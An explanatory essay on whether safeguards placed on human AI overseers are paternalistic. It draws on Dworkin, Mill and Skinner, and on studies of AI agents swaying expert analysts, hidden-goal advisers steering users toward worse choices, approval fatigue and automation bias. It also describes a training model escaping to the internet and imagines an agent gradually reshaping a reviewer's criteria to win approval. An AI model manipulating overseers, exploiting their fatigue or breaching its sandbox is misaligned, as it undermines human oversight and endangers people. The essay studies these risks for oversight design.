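# Can Safeguards on AI Overseers Be Justified by Their Role and Their Consent?

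## AI overseers, their safeguards and the charge of paternalism

An AI overseer is a person whose job includes monitoring an AI system and approving, correcting or stopping what it does. Organisations rely on overseers to catch errors and dangerous actions that technical precautions miss, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. But a system that can write and argue may be able to persuade its overseer to approve something they should not. To prevent this, an organisation can adopt safeguards, which are rules or measures that restrict, watch or test the overseer so that the AI system cannot steer the overseer's decisions. Because these safeguards apply to competent adults, critics can call them paternalistic for treating professionals as if they could not be trusted to judge an argument for themselves.

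### Who the overseers are

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation must assign the job and train people for it, so a customer who happens to notice a chatbot's mistake is not an overseer. In one example, a hospital tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologists on shift are its users, while the overseers include the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for changes in the tool's behaviour over time.

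Some overseers are experts in the subject, such as doctors or judges, while others are trained only to spot AI failures. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, makes this distinction and also separates the overseer from the user. When a patient talks to a mental-health chatbot, the patient is the user, and the overseer is the person who watches the exchange for signs of danger.

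OpenAI oversees its training runs with automated monitors that alert human responders when something may call for intervention. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

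Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a central service called Control Room cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still decide to intervene. If a person makes that decision, persuasion can influence it before the 35 seconds begin.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

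*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that a person is an effective overseer of an AI system if and only if they meet four conditions, each to a degree that suits the context.

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a complaints form that nobody reads.
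- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep undermines this, as does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer means to reduce risks while giving other people's interests their due. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour fails here, however alert and well informed.

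On this account, the first three conditions together constitute moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions.

Persuasion by an AI system would not reduce an overseer's causal power, because the controls would still work. But a misleading account of what the system is doing damages epistemic access, and an overseer who comes to share the system's aims may no longer have fitting intentions. Whether persuasion also undermines self-control depends on how the term is defined. Sterz and colleagues mostly have fatigue, intoxication and illness in mind, but Ditz and colleagues extend the idea to include making decisions free of malicious outside influence, so their definition would cover manipulation.

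An overseer can also go wrong without being persuaded. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when the system performs well, because it is then reasonable for people to turn their attention elsewhere.

### An invented reviewer and six safeguards

Ruth Tolland is a fictional reviewer at a fictional AI company whose AI agent maintains the software of several hospitals. The agent makes routine changes on its own, but Tolland must review any proposal to change access permissions or move patient records. She sees the proposed action, a log of the agent's recent work and its written justification, and she can question the agent in a chat window before she approves the action, refuses it or stops the whole job. She has twelve years of experience in computer security, and at home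 she uses the public version of the same model to plan holidays and argue about novels.

Her employer considers six safeguards:

1. *A second approver.* Another reviewer must separately agree before a risky action goes ahead.
2. *Limits on direct contact with the model.* Tolland may not chat with the agent, or may read its justification only after she has recorded her own view.
3. *Monitoring of her communications.* The company records and reads what passes between her and the agent.
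4. *Unannounced manipulation tests.* From time to time the company sends her a fake request designed to talk her into a bad approval.
5. *Removal from duty after signs of influence.* If she starts to approve things she cannot explain, the company takes her off reviewing.
6. *Limits on off-duty use.* She may not use the same model at home, or only for certain purposes.

Of these safeguards, requiring a second approver has the most support in existing rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition at a distance, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not cover policing, migration, border control or asylum where the check is disproportionate under European or national law. The rules for this class of system do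 not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. OpenAI's current *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That control protects the weights from unauthorised access and does not address the risk that a model wins over its overseer.

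The closest thing to a limit on contact is a recommendation about timing. Sterz and colleagues discuss a judge who sees a software-generated score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. A high score acts as an anchor, drawing the judge's attention to whatever fits it. One remedy they suggest is to show the output only after the person has reached a view alone. A ban on conversation with the model would go much further, and here it is hypothetical.

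General forms of monitoring already exist. OpenAI screens its personnel and watches for anomalous internal activity to protect against insider threats. In its *Human review* guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log reviewers' decisions and their reasons for overriding an AI system. Reading an overseer's messages for signs that a model is gaining influence would be a new use of monitoring.

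The manipulation tests resemble tests already proposed for human reviewers and other staff. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" among its options to consider, in which an organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information to check that the review is meaningful. Ditz and colleagues recommend role-play exercises and simulated phishing campaigns, in which staff receive fake fraudulent messages. A test in which a model tries to argue Tolland into an approval is hypothetical, but it would differ only slightly from these.

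The last two safeguards, removal from duty and off-duty limits, are entirely hypothetical. The ICO wants a way to re-examine or overturn decisions in case of a "rogue human reviewer", but this would not affect the reviewer's job. Ditz and colleagues include neither safeguard in the protective measures they propose. Off-duty limits are also the most intrusive of the six, because they restrict what Tolland does outside work.

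### What makes an interference paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another when three things hold:

- *Interference*: the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- *No consent*: the person has not consented to it.
- *Purpose*: the first party acts only because it believes the act will improve the person's welfare, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

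Dworkin counts lying and imposing requirements as clear cases of interference, which covers the manipulation tests and most of the other safeguards. The second approver is harder to classify, because Tolland can still refuse any action and loses only the power to approve alone. On the consent condition, Dworkin distinguishes acting without a person's consent from acting against the person's will. Someone who does not know about an interference has neither agreed to it nor refused it. Tolland is in that position on the day of an unannounced test, unless an earlier general agreement covers it.

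The purpose condition depends on the word "only", and Dworkin himself asks whether that word makes it too strong, since people often act from mixed motives. A legislature might pass a law for paternalistic reasons when sufficient non-paternalistic reasons were also available. Tolland's employer could likewise want both to spare her the distress of a disastrous mistake and to protect patients.

Calling an act paternalistic does not settle whether it is wrong. Soft paternalism is the view that interfering with a person for their own good is justified only to find out whether their choice is informed and voluntary, or to stop a choice that is not. Hard paternalism is the view that such interference is sometimes justified even when the choice is informed and voluntary. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because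 he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage and let him go if he does, while a hard paternalist might stop him from crossing even then.

### The objection

Tolland's employer hired her for her judgement. The ICO expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge an AI system's decisions, which means they should be able to weigh a case on its merits. Yet the company now wants to decide which arguments she may hear. Her neighbour, who knows nothing about computer security, can spend all night using the same model to produce arguments for anything, and nobody proposes to stop him. It would be odd if Tolland had less freedom to hear arguments because she is skilled at judging them.

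The objector will say that an argument, unlike a drug slipped into a drink, changes Tolland's mind by offering reasons, and she is better placed than almost anyone to examine them. Suppose the agent asks to copy patient records to an outside server and argues that the hospital's own backup is failing. If the agent is right, a rule that keeps her from the argument also keeps her from a fact she needs, and so damages the epistemic access that makes her useful. Epistemic paternalism is interference with a person's inquiry, without their consent, in order to improve their beliefs, and limits on contact look like a plain case of it.

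On the Kantian views that Dworkin describes, paternalism also fails to respect people, because denying adults the right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them merely as means to their own good. The manipulation tests are most open to this objection because they work by deception. Strict Kantians prohibit lying even to prevent harm to third parties, so they would reject the defence that the company lied to Tolland for the patients' sake. Dworkin adds that one can accept some lies to prevent harm to others and still hold that paternalism is always wrong.

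If Tolland refuses a request on Monday and approves it on Thursday after hearing a new argument, she may have been manipulated or she may have learned something, and the two can look the same from outside. If the company counts every change of mind as a reason to remove her from duty, her safest course is never to change her mind, which would make her a worse reviewer.

The charge of paternalism does not depend on overseers being immune to influence. The objector can accept evidence that AI output sways experts, and reply that bad arguments sway everybody and that the respectful way to correct an adult is with a better argument.

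### Where the answers aim

The objection combines two complaints, that the safeguards are paternalistic and that they are disrespectful. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires all three of its conditions, so a defender can defeat the first complaint by showing that one of them fails. The second may still hold. A company that reads Tolland's messages purely for the patients' sake is not acting paternalistically, but it may still be acting on an insultingly low opinion of her.

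Those who justify the safeguards as protection for other people deny that the purpose condition is met. If Tolland approves the wrong transfer, the patients whose records leak suffer most of the harm, and the company can say that it acts to protect them.

Role obligations, the moral requirements that attach to an institutional role, can be used to argue that the interference condition is not met. Tolland may believe whatever convinces her as a private person, but on this view she never had the liberty as a reviewer to approve a transfer on whatever ground convinced her, so a rule about how she reaches approvals takes away nothing she was entitled to. The argument is weakest for the off-duty limits, which apply when she is a private person again.

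Fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that people owe when they hold discretionary power over someone else's interests, is relevant to both of those conditions. If Tolland holds her power to approve on behalf of patients, she was never free to use it as she pleased, and the rules governing its use exist for the patients' benefit.

One answer to the charge of paternalism is that the overseer consented to the safeguards when she read the terms and took the job, so the no-consent condition is not met. The weight of her consent depends on whether she could realistically have refused, so pressure at work threatens this answer more than the others.

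Soft paternalists can accept that the company is acting paternalistically, since it interferes with Tolland without her consent and for her own good. They can still defend the interference by arguing that an approval she gives under manipulation is not an informed and voluntary choice. It is disputed whether anyone can clearly distinguish informed and voluntary choices from other choices.

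## How much AI sways expert judgement, and whether experts notice

If the respectful way to correct an adult is to offer a better argument, someone first has to notice that a worse one has persuaded them. An overseer who knows that an AI system changed her mind can look for counterarguments, but she has no reason to look if she believes she reached the view alone. The objection to safeguards therefore depends partly on how far AI output moves experts' judgement and how well they detect it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment on both in October 2026.

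### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* on practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. They recruited 61 analysts, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

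Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for farms. Participants had to estimate the service's effect on productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. The cooperative's board had set the decision threshold at a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

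Farms had chosen whether to enrol, so simply comparing enrolled farms with the rest could mislead. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) sets out the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports how often analysts sided with the agent on each decision.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Sided with the agent |
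|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

On the third decision, a levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled and unenrolled farms after allowing for other differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over time.

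For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers instructed the agent to make the best honest case for its option, without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This means that the agent's support for an option raised the probability that an analyst would choose it by 72 percentage points.

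Analysts who had taken a side before the agent made its case switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. This means that very little of the switching would have happened anyway.

These figures probably overstate the influence of an agent in everyday use. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences so that they could measure the effect, and they studied only one task in one profession with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. An ordinary agent might have a weaker preference or mention both options without prompting. But the experiment required the agent to argue honestly, and a system trying to get a dangerous action approved might not argue honestly.

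### From the method to the recommendation

A fifth coin flip set which recommendation the agent favoured, and here the agent's effect was much weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, against 36% when it favoured the alternative. The statistical tests are inconclusive. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a p-value of 0.037 for the unadjusted comparison and 0.069 for the main model, which adjusts for some of the participants' characteristics. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent had no influence, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. TecnoAndroid adds that both tests were one-tailed, meaning they were designed to detect only an effect in the agent's direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the values and put both above 0.05.

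The researchers also checked whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The agent's preference seemed to make this 23 percentage points more likely, but the result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

Their explanation for the weaker effect is that by this stage the analysts had already calculated a number, and the board had told them what number would justify expansion. It is harder for an agent to argue against a visible result than to argue about how to produce it.

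But the agent had already influenced how the analysts produced the number. Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation to extend or close the service using only the agent's preferences on the four questions of method. They were right 82% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure. It does suggest that an agent can influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing small, defensible choices of method.

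Ruth Tolland could be open to the same kind of influence. An agent trying to move patient records could argue over several weeks about which transfers count as routine, which logs are worth reading and how to score risk. By the time a suspicious transfer reached her, her own criteria might favour it, so the agent might never need to persuade her that it was acceptable.

### When following the agent is reasonable

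This doesn't prove that the analysts judged badly. Studies of overreliance usually use questions with known answers, so accepting a wrong recommendation counts as relying too much and rejecting a right one counts as relying too little. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead chose questions with no single right answer. An analyst who followed the agent on any of them ended up with a method a competent colleague could defend.

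TecnoAndroid points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not by itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. People accept arguments from colleagues all the time. If an analyst with no strong view on whether large farms should count for more heard a good reason to weight farms by production and did so, she did what a good analyst should.

The agent may also have improved the work. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The comparison is weak because participants chose their own group and those who worked alone had less experience on average. Still, the absence of AI influence is not a good enough reason to treat the unaided analysts' judgement as sound.

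An employer should worry that if the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would have heard an equally good case for the other option and probably accepted it. Each argument was a real reason, and the analysts did nothing irrational at any single step. But judging a close question means weighing the reasons on both sides, and most analysts seem to have gone with whichever side they heard, so the coin toss determined most of their method.

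A coin's effects would tend to cancel out across many analysts, whereas a model with a consistent preference would push them all the same way. The researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent confirmation, including in evaluations of AI safety. Similarly, if Tolland and her colleague, as second approver, both read the same agent's justification before deciding, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

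### Advisers with a hidden aim

The Greenfields agent gained nothing from the choices it argued for. Other experiments have given AI advisers an aim that conflicts with the user's interests. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that September. In it, 233 people rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best.

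One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and a third had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Unlike the advice at Greenfields, the misaligned advice was designed to lead people towards choices that were worse for them.

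Google DeepMind's 2026 study of harmful manipulation was much larger, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but its effects differed between the three domains, so a reassuring result in one would not show that the model is harmless in another. How often the model attempted manipulation also did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. This complicates any plan to protect Tolland by monitoring her chats, because the amount of recognisable manipulation in a transcript might not show whether the chat changed her mind.

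Neither study tested professional overseers. Choosing a fitness tracker takes little specialist knowledge, and Tolland should be harder to fool about access permissions than a shopper is about subscriptions. The Greenfields results give some reason not to rely on that, since IT之家 reports that none of research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. But the experiment had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect.

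### Automation bias and worn-down overseers

AI suggestions can also mislead people without any attempt at persuasion, through automation bias. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions and always allowed them to answer "I don't know". People who saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions became far less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

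The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, cites evidence that skilled mammogram readers did worse on difficult cancers when they had a computer aid. This may be because readers who expect the software to mark a tumour search less carefully where it has marked nothing.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes such failures more likely. An agent produces plans, tool calls and long passages of reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough requests, people develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents also often take shortcuts, assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

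In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that AI use similarly weakens critical thinking and the ability to spot anomalies. They also suggest that this could affect later models, because developers train models partly on human feedback, and careless approvals may train the next model to do careless work.

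This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. The research on automation goes back decades, but some of the findings about AI agents come from self-reports and small early studies. The paper is also mainly about users who act as overseers, such as a programmer who wants the code finished but must also check it. The agent isn't helping Tolland finish a project of her own, so she has one less temptation to approve its requests quickly. She would still face the stream of requests, and the skills she built over twelve years in security could fade if she spent the next five clicking through an agent's proposals.

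Fatigue and lost skill also weaken the objector's preferred remedy of better arguments. These can help someone who has weighed a bad argument and accepted it, but they do much less for a reviewer who approved the request without reading it.

### Whether experts can tell

After the Greenfields task, 52% of the analysts who answered a questionnaire rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to explain their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

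The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret. Someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason, and may see no need to say where she first heard it. Most scientists could not name the source of every argument they use. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. TecnoAndroid notes that it is unclear whether they knew they were presenting the agent's explanations as their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they went along with it without being persuaded.

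According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced analysts who felt that the recommendation was their own about as much as those who gave the agent more of the credit. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest, so confidence didn't indicate who had been influenced either. If Tolland's employer asked her whether the agent had influenced her, it would learn very little from a sincere "no".

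The Transmitter suggests why experts may be poor judges of how much AI sways them. A specialist can often spot a wrong suggestion, but noticing that one's whole sense of a problem has shifted is a different mental task. The magazine gives the older example of estate agents, whose valuations of a house followed its listing price though most denied that the price had affected them. At Greenfields no suggestion was wrong, so an analyst who checked each one for errors would have found no reason for suspicion.

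People do not reliably detect a hostile adviser either. In the financial decisions of the *Proceedings* experiment, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The gap suggests that some people sensed a problem, but most did not. A similar pattern appears in ordinary use, at much lower rates. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs that the AI had distorted the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300, and the user's actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mitchell and colleagues add that users tended to rate such conversations favourably.

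An employer that wants to know whether an AI system is influencing its overseers needs evidence besides the overseers' own impressions. A separate, philosophical question is whether a choice is still voluntary when the person cannot detect what shaped it.

### What might help

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. They also want organisations to decide explicitly which decisions people must make themselves. Turner suggests giving an agent a file of standing instructions to state each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Unlike a ban on contact, these measures would give the overseer more arguments to consider, so the objector should welcome them.

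Sterz and colleagues also suggest asking for the expert's view first as one remedy for anchoring. The Greenfields data offer qualified support for it. Analysts who had taken a side against the agent kept to it in 40% of cases, whereas analysts overall went against the agent only 14% of the time. But the researchers did not randomly assign analysts to take a side early, and those who did may have been more stubborn or better informed. And a 60% rate of switching would be alarming in someone reviewing dangerous actions. The more dependable benefit may be that, if Tolland writes down her view before she reads the agent's justification, she and her employer can at least see if she changed her mind, and ask why.

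Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on fatigue and loss of skill. They ask developers to add friction at important moments and to build interfaces that help overseers keep track of what an agent is doing. They want employers to train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention and keep them practising the underlying work. These proposals draw on long experience with automation in other fields, but that experience does not show how well they would work against an agent trying to win approval.

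### What remains unmeasured

The evidence that AI systems can sway overseers is indirect but strong. These systems have swayed specialists with honest arguments and members of the public with dishonest ones. The evidence that overseers would fail to notice is weaker. It comes mainly from one questionnaire given to a few dozen analysts, along with older findings about other kinds of influence.

The analysts at Greenfields were also using the agent as an assistant, not overseeing it. The problem was fictional, and they had no reason to suspect that the agent was taking sides. Tolland knows that her job is to catch the agent's mistakes, which might make her more sceptical. Nobody knows how much more, because the researchers did not warn any of the analysts about the agent's preferences.

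The largest gap in this evidence concerns long-term use. Half of the analysts who used the agent finished within 65 minutes, while a real overseer might deal with the same model every working day for years. Over that time she could learn its habits and become harder to fool, but she could also grow fond of it, or so used to its being right that she stops checking. None of these experiments followed working overseers through months of contact with a model that had an incentive to win their approval, which is the situation employers would design the safeguards for.

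## Safeguards that protect other people

The first answer to the charge of paternalism is that the safeguards Ruth Tolland resents are there to protect the patients whose records could leak. This answer holds whatever she agreed to, but only if the safeguards actually protect someone.

### Mill's drunken policeman

The best-known example comes from John Stuart Mill, one of paternalism's most famous opponents. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may not force an adult to do something merely because it would be good for that adult. It follows that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but Mill added that "a soldier or a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty". The policeman may have drunk no more than his neighbour, but he has made himself unable to perform a definite duty to the public. In Mill's view, conduct is no longer a matter of personal liberty once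 it involves definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to another person or to the public.

Mill held that a man who squanders his money and cannot pay his debts may be punished for wronging his creditors but not for his extravagance, since he would have wronged them just as much by putting their money into a prudent investment. By the same reasoning, Tolland's employer may concern itself with what she approves, but not with whether she is gullible in general. She wrongs nobody if the model persuades her at home that a dull novel is a masterpiece.

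Her approvals easily meet the standard of definite risk, because they affect particular hospitals and the records of identifiable patients. Approvals of a chatbot's restaurant tips would barely meet it. Mill thought society should tolerate remoter harms for the sake of freedom when a person breaches no specific duty and hurts no identifiable individual. If society was going to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly than pretend to be preserving their usefulness to others. An employer that cited "the patients" to justify every rule about its reviewers' private lives would be open to the same complaint.

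The comparison with the policeman is imperfect, because he has already turned up drunk and Tolland has done nothing wrong. Her employer wants to prevent a failure, and Mill treated prevention separately from punishment. He accepted that governments should take precautions against crimes and accidents, but thought this power much easier to abuse than the power to punish, since almost any legitimate freedom makes some kind of wrongdoing easier.

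Mill's own proposals were restrained. He would have allowed a special penalty for getting drunk, but only for people already convicted of violence while drunk. He opposed requiring a medical certificate for every sale of poison because it would obstruct honest buyers. He preferred a register of each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would hardly inconvenience legitimate buyers but would make undetected misuse difficult. By that standard, a log of everything the agent writes to Tolland is easier to defend than a ban on talking to it.

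### When the motives are mixed

Employers rarely act for only one reason, so it helps to ask whether the employer would keep the safeguard if it did not benefit the overseer.

Even if Tolland would feel no guilt after a leak and suffer no consequences, a sensible employer would still want a second approver, so her welfare cannot be the only reason for having one. The company might also limit her to an hour a day of chat with the agent because longer sessions leave reviewers lonely and anxious. If those effects never reach her work, the limit serves only her own good and is paternalistic unless she agreed to it. But if lonely reviewers also approve more bad requests, the company has a reason to keep the limit even for a reviewer who gains nothing from it.

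An employer might answer the test dishonestly or not know its own motives, so the details of the rule are often better evidence of its purpose. A chat limit meant to protect patients would apply to whoever approves risky actions, and would stop applying to Tolland once she moved to another job. A limit meant to protect staff from loneliness would also cover engineers who talk to the agent all day and approve nothing.

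A safeguard can pass the test without protecting the public. The company could read Tolland's chats to guard its trade secrets or prepare for a lawsuit. These motives aren't paternalistic, but they have nothing to do with patients. A second test is whether the employer would keep the safeguard if it did the *patients* no good. If so, the employer has some other reason for it, and that reason needs its own defence.

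### Whether the public has accepted the risk

Some rules that restrict one group to protect another are still paternalistic. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pure from impure paternalism. Pure paternalism restricts only the people it protects, as when a beach forbids swimming because no lifeguard is there. Impure paternalism also restricts people outside the protected group. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. The manufacturers harm smokers, but smokers who know the facts have consented to that harm, so the ban overrides the smokers' choice for their own good. A ban on air pollution is not paternalistic, because the people who breathe the air have not consented to the pollution.

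Tolland's case resembles pollution because the patients did not choose the agent and could avoid it only by going to another hospital or doing without treatment. Most of them have probably never heard of it. The hospital's managers signed a contract with her employer, but the patients did not accept the risk by that contract. Protecting them from a misled reviewer is therefore neither pure nor impure paternalism.

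Whether a safeguard is paternalistic could depend on the product. Suppose a company sells a personal AI agent and offers a cheaper version in which only one person checks risky actions. The company explains the danger clearly, and some adults choose that version. If a regulator then required a second approver purely for those customers' own good, the rule would be paternalistic towards the customers, even though it would restrict the reviewers. It would still not be paternalistic towards the reviewers. The customers' consent would cover only risks to themselves, but an agent that sends messages and moves money can also hurt people who never subscribed.

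### Testing train crews

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far a government may go in checking workers whose mistakes can kill other people. The Federal Railroad Administration had found at least 21 significant train accidents between 1972 and 1983 in which alcohol or drugs were a probable cause or a contributing factor. *Fourth Amendment* (Mallory, 1990) reports that those accidents killed 25 people, injured 61 and caused about $19 million in property damage.

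The railroad industry already had a rule, known as Rule G, that banned workers from drinking or taking drugs on duty and allowed them to be fired for it. It relied on supervisors and colleagues to notice and report offenders, and they caught few. A 1979 study of seven large railroads classed 23% of operating staff as problem drinkers and estimated that one worker in eight had drunk on duty at least once during the year. The U.S. Department of Justice told the Court that the regulator's attempts to encourage voluntary action had not consistently succeeded.

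The regulator then required railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents, including any train accident that killed someone. It also allowed breath and urine tests after certain violations, such as speeding or ignoring a signal. The railroad didn't need a reason to suspect the particular worker in either case. Anyone who refused a required test lost safety-related duties for nine months, though they could ask for a hearing.

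Railway unions sued, arguing that the tests were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, and won in the appeals court. A few weeks before that ruling, investigators had partly blamed an engineer's drug impairment for a 1987 collision in Maryland that killed 16 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Testing of Rail Workers in Mishaps Barred*. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by seven votes to two.

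*The Warrant Requirement*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, reprints much of Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion. Kennedy reasoned that these workers' duties put other people at such risk that even a momentary lapse could be disastrous. Supervisors could not rely on noticing impairment, because an impaired worker seldom shows signs that a lay person, or often even a doctor, can detect. The tests were standardised and left managers little discretion, and workers in a heavily regulated industry could expect some checks on their fitness. The prospect of a test would also deter workers from drinking.

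The government had mixed motives. At the hearing before the U.S. Supreme Court, Attorney General Dick Thornburgh said the rules protected railroad employees, the travelling public and the communities along the tracks. But the government would have had ample reason to test engineers even if they gained nothing from it. Protecting employees was also only partly paternalistic, because a drunk engineer endangers the rest of the crew.

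Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by Justice William Brennan. *Thurgood Marshall's Prescient Warning*, a 2013 blog post, reprints a condensed version of the dissent. Marshall did not dispute that drugs were a serious problem, but he argued that an obvious need for action calls for extra vigilance against excess, because grave threats to liberty often arise in times of urgency. Mallory agrees with him and argues that judges who weigh public safety against privacy in this way can reach whichever result they like. Volyn, Mogan and White (1992), in *The Supreme Court As Risk Manager*, criticize both sides for concentrating on technical matters and paying too little attention to the social values behind privacy.

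Marshall's warning applies with some force to AI, because a company that builds powerful systems can always describe a catastrophe large enough to outweigh any reviewer's privacy. One protection is to demand evidence of the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Uphold Drug Tests for Rail, Customs Workers* reported that the Court upheld drug tests for some customs officers on the same day as *Skinner*, but this time Justices Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens joined the dissenters. Scalia explained that he saw no evidence in the customs case of frequent drug or alcohol use or of a link to grave harm, both of which had been shown in the railroad case.

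Employers of AI overseers have no list of 21 accidents. They have experiments in which AI agents swayed analysts and ordinary users, but none of these tested working overseers. Employers need not wait for the first disaster to act, but the weaker their evidence, the stronger the case for starting with mild, easily reversed safeguards.

*Skinner* can guide the reasoning here but does not settle the law, because the Fourth Amendment restrains governments and the railroads were carrying out a government programme. The comparison is also limited because no test can measure how far a model has influenced someone, whereas a laboratory can measure alcohol in blood. Tolland cannot decide not to be fooled in the way an engineer can decide not to drink before a shift, because a person who is being fooled thinks she is judging well. Unannounced manipulation tests might make her more careful, but they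 could not deter her as Kennedy expected drug tests to deter train crews.

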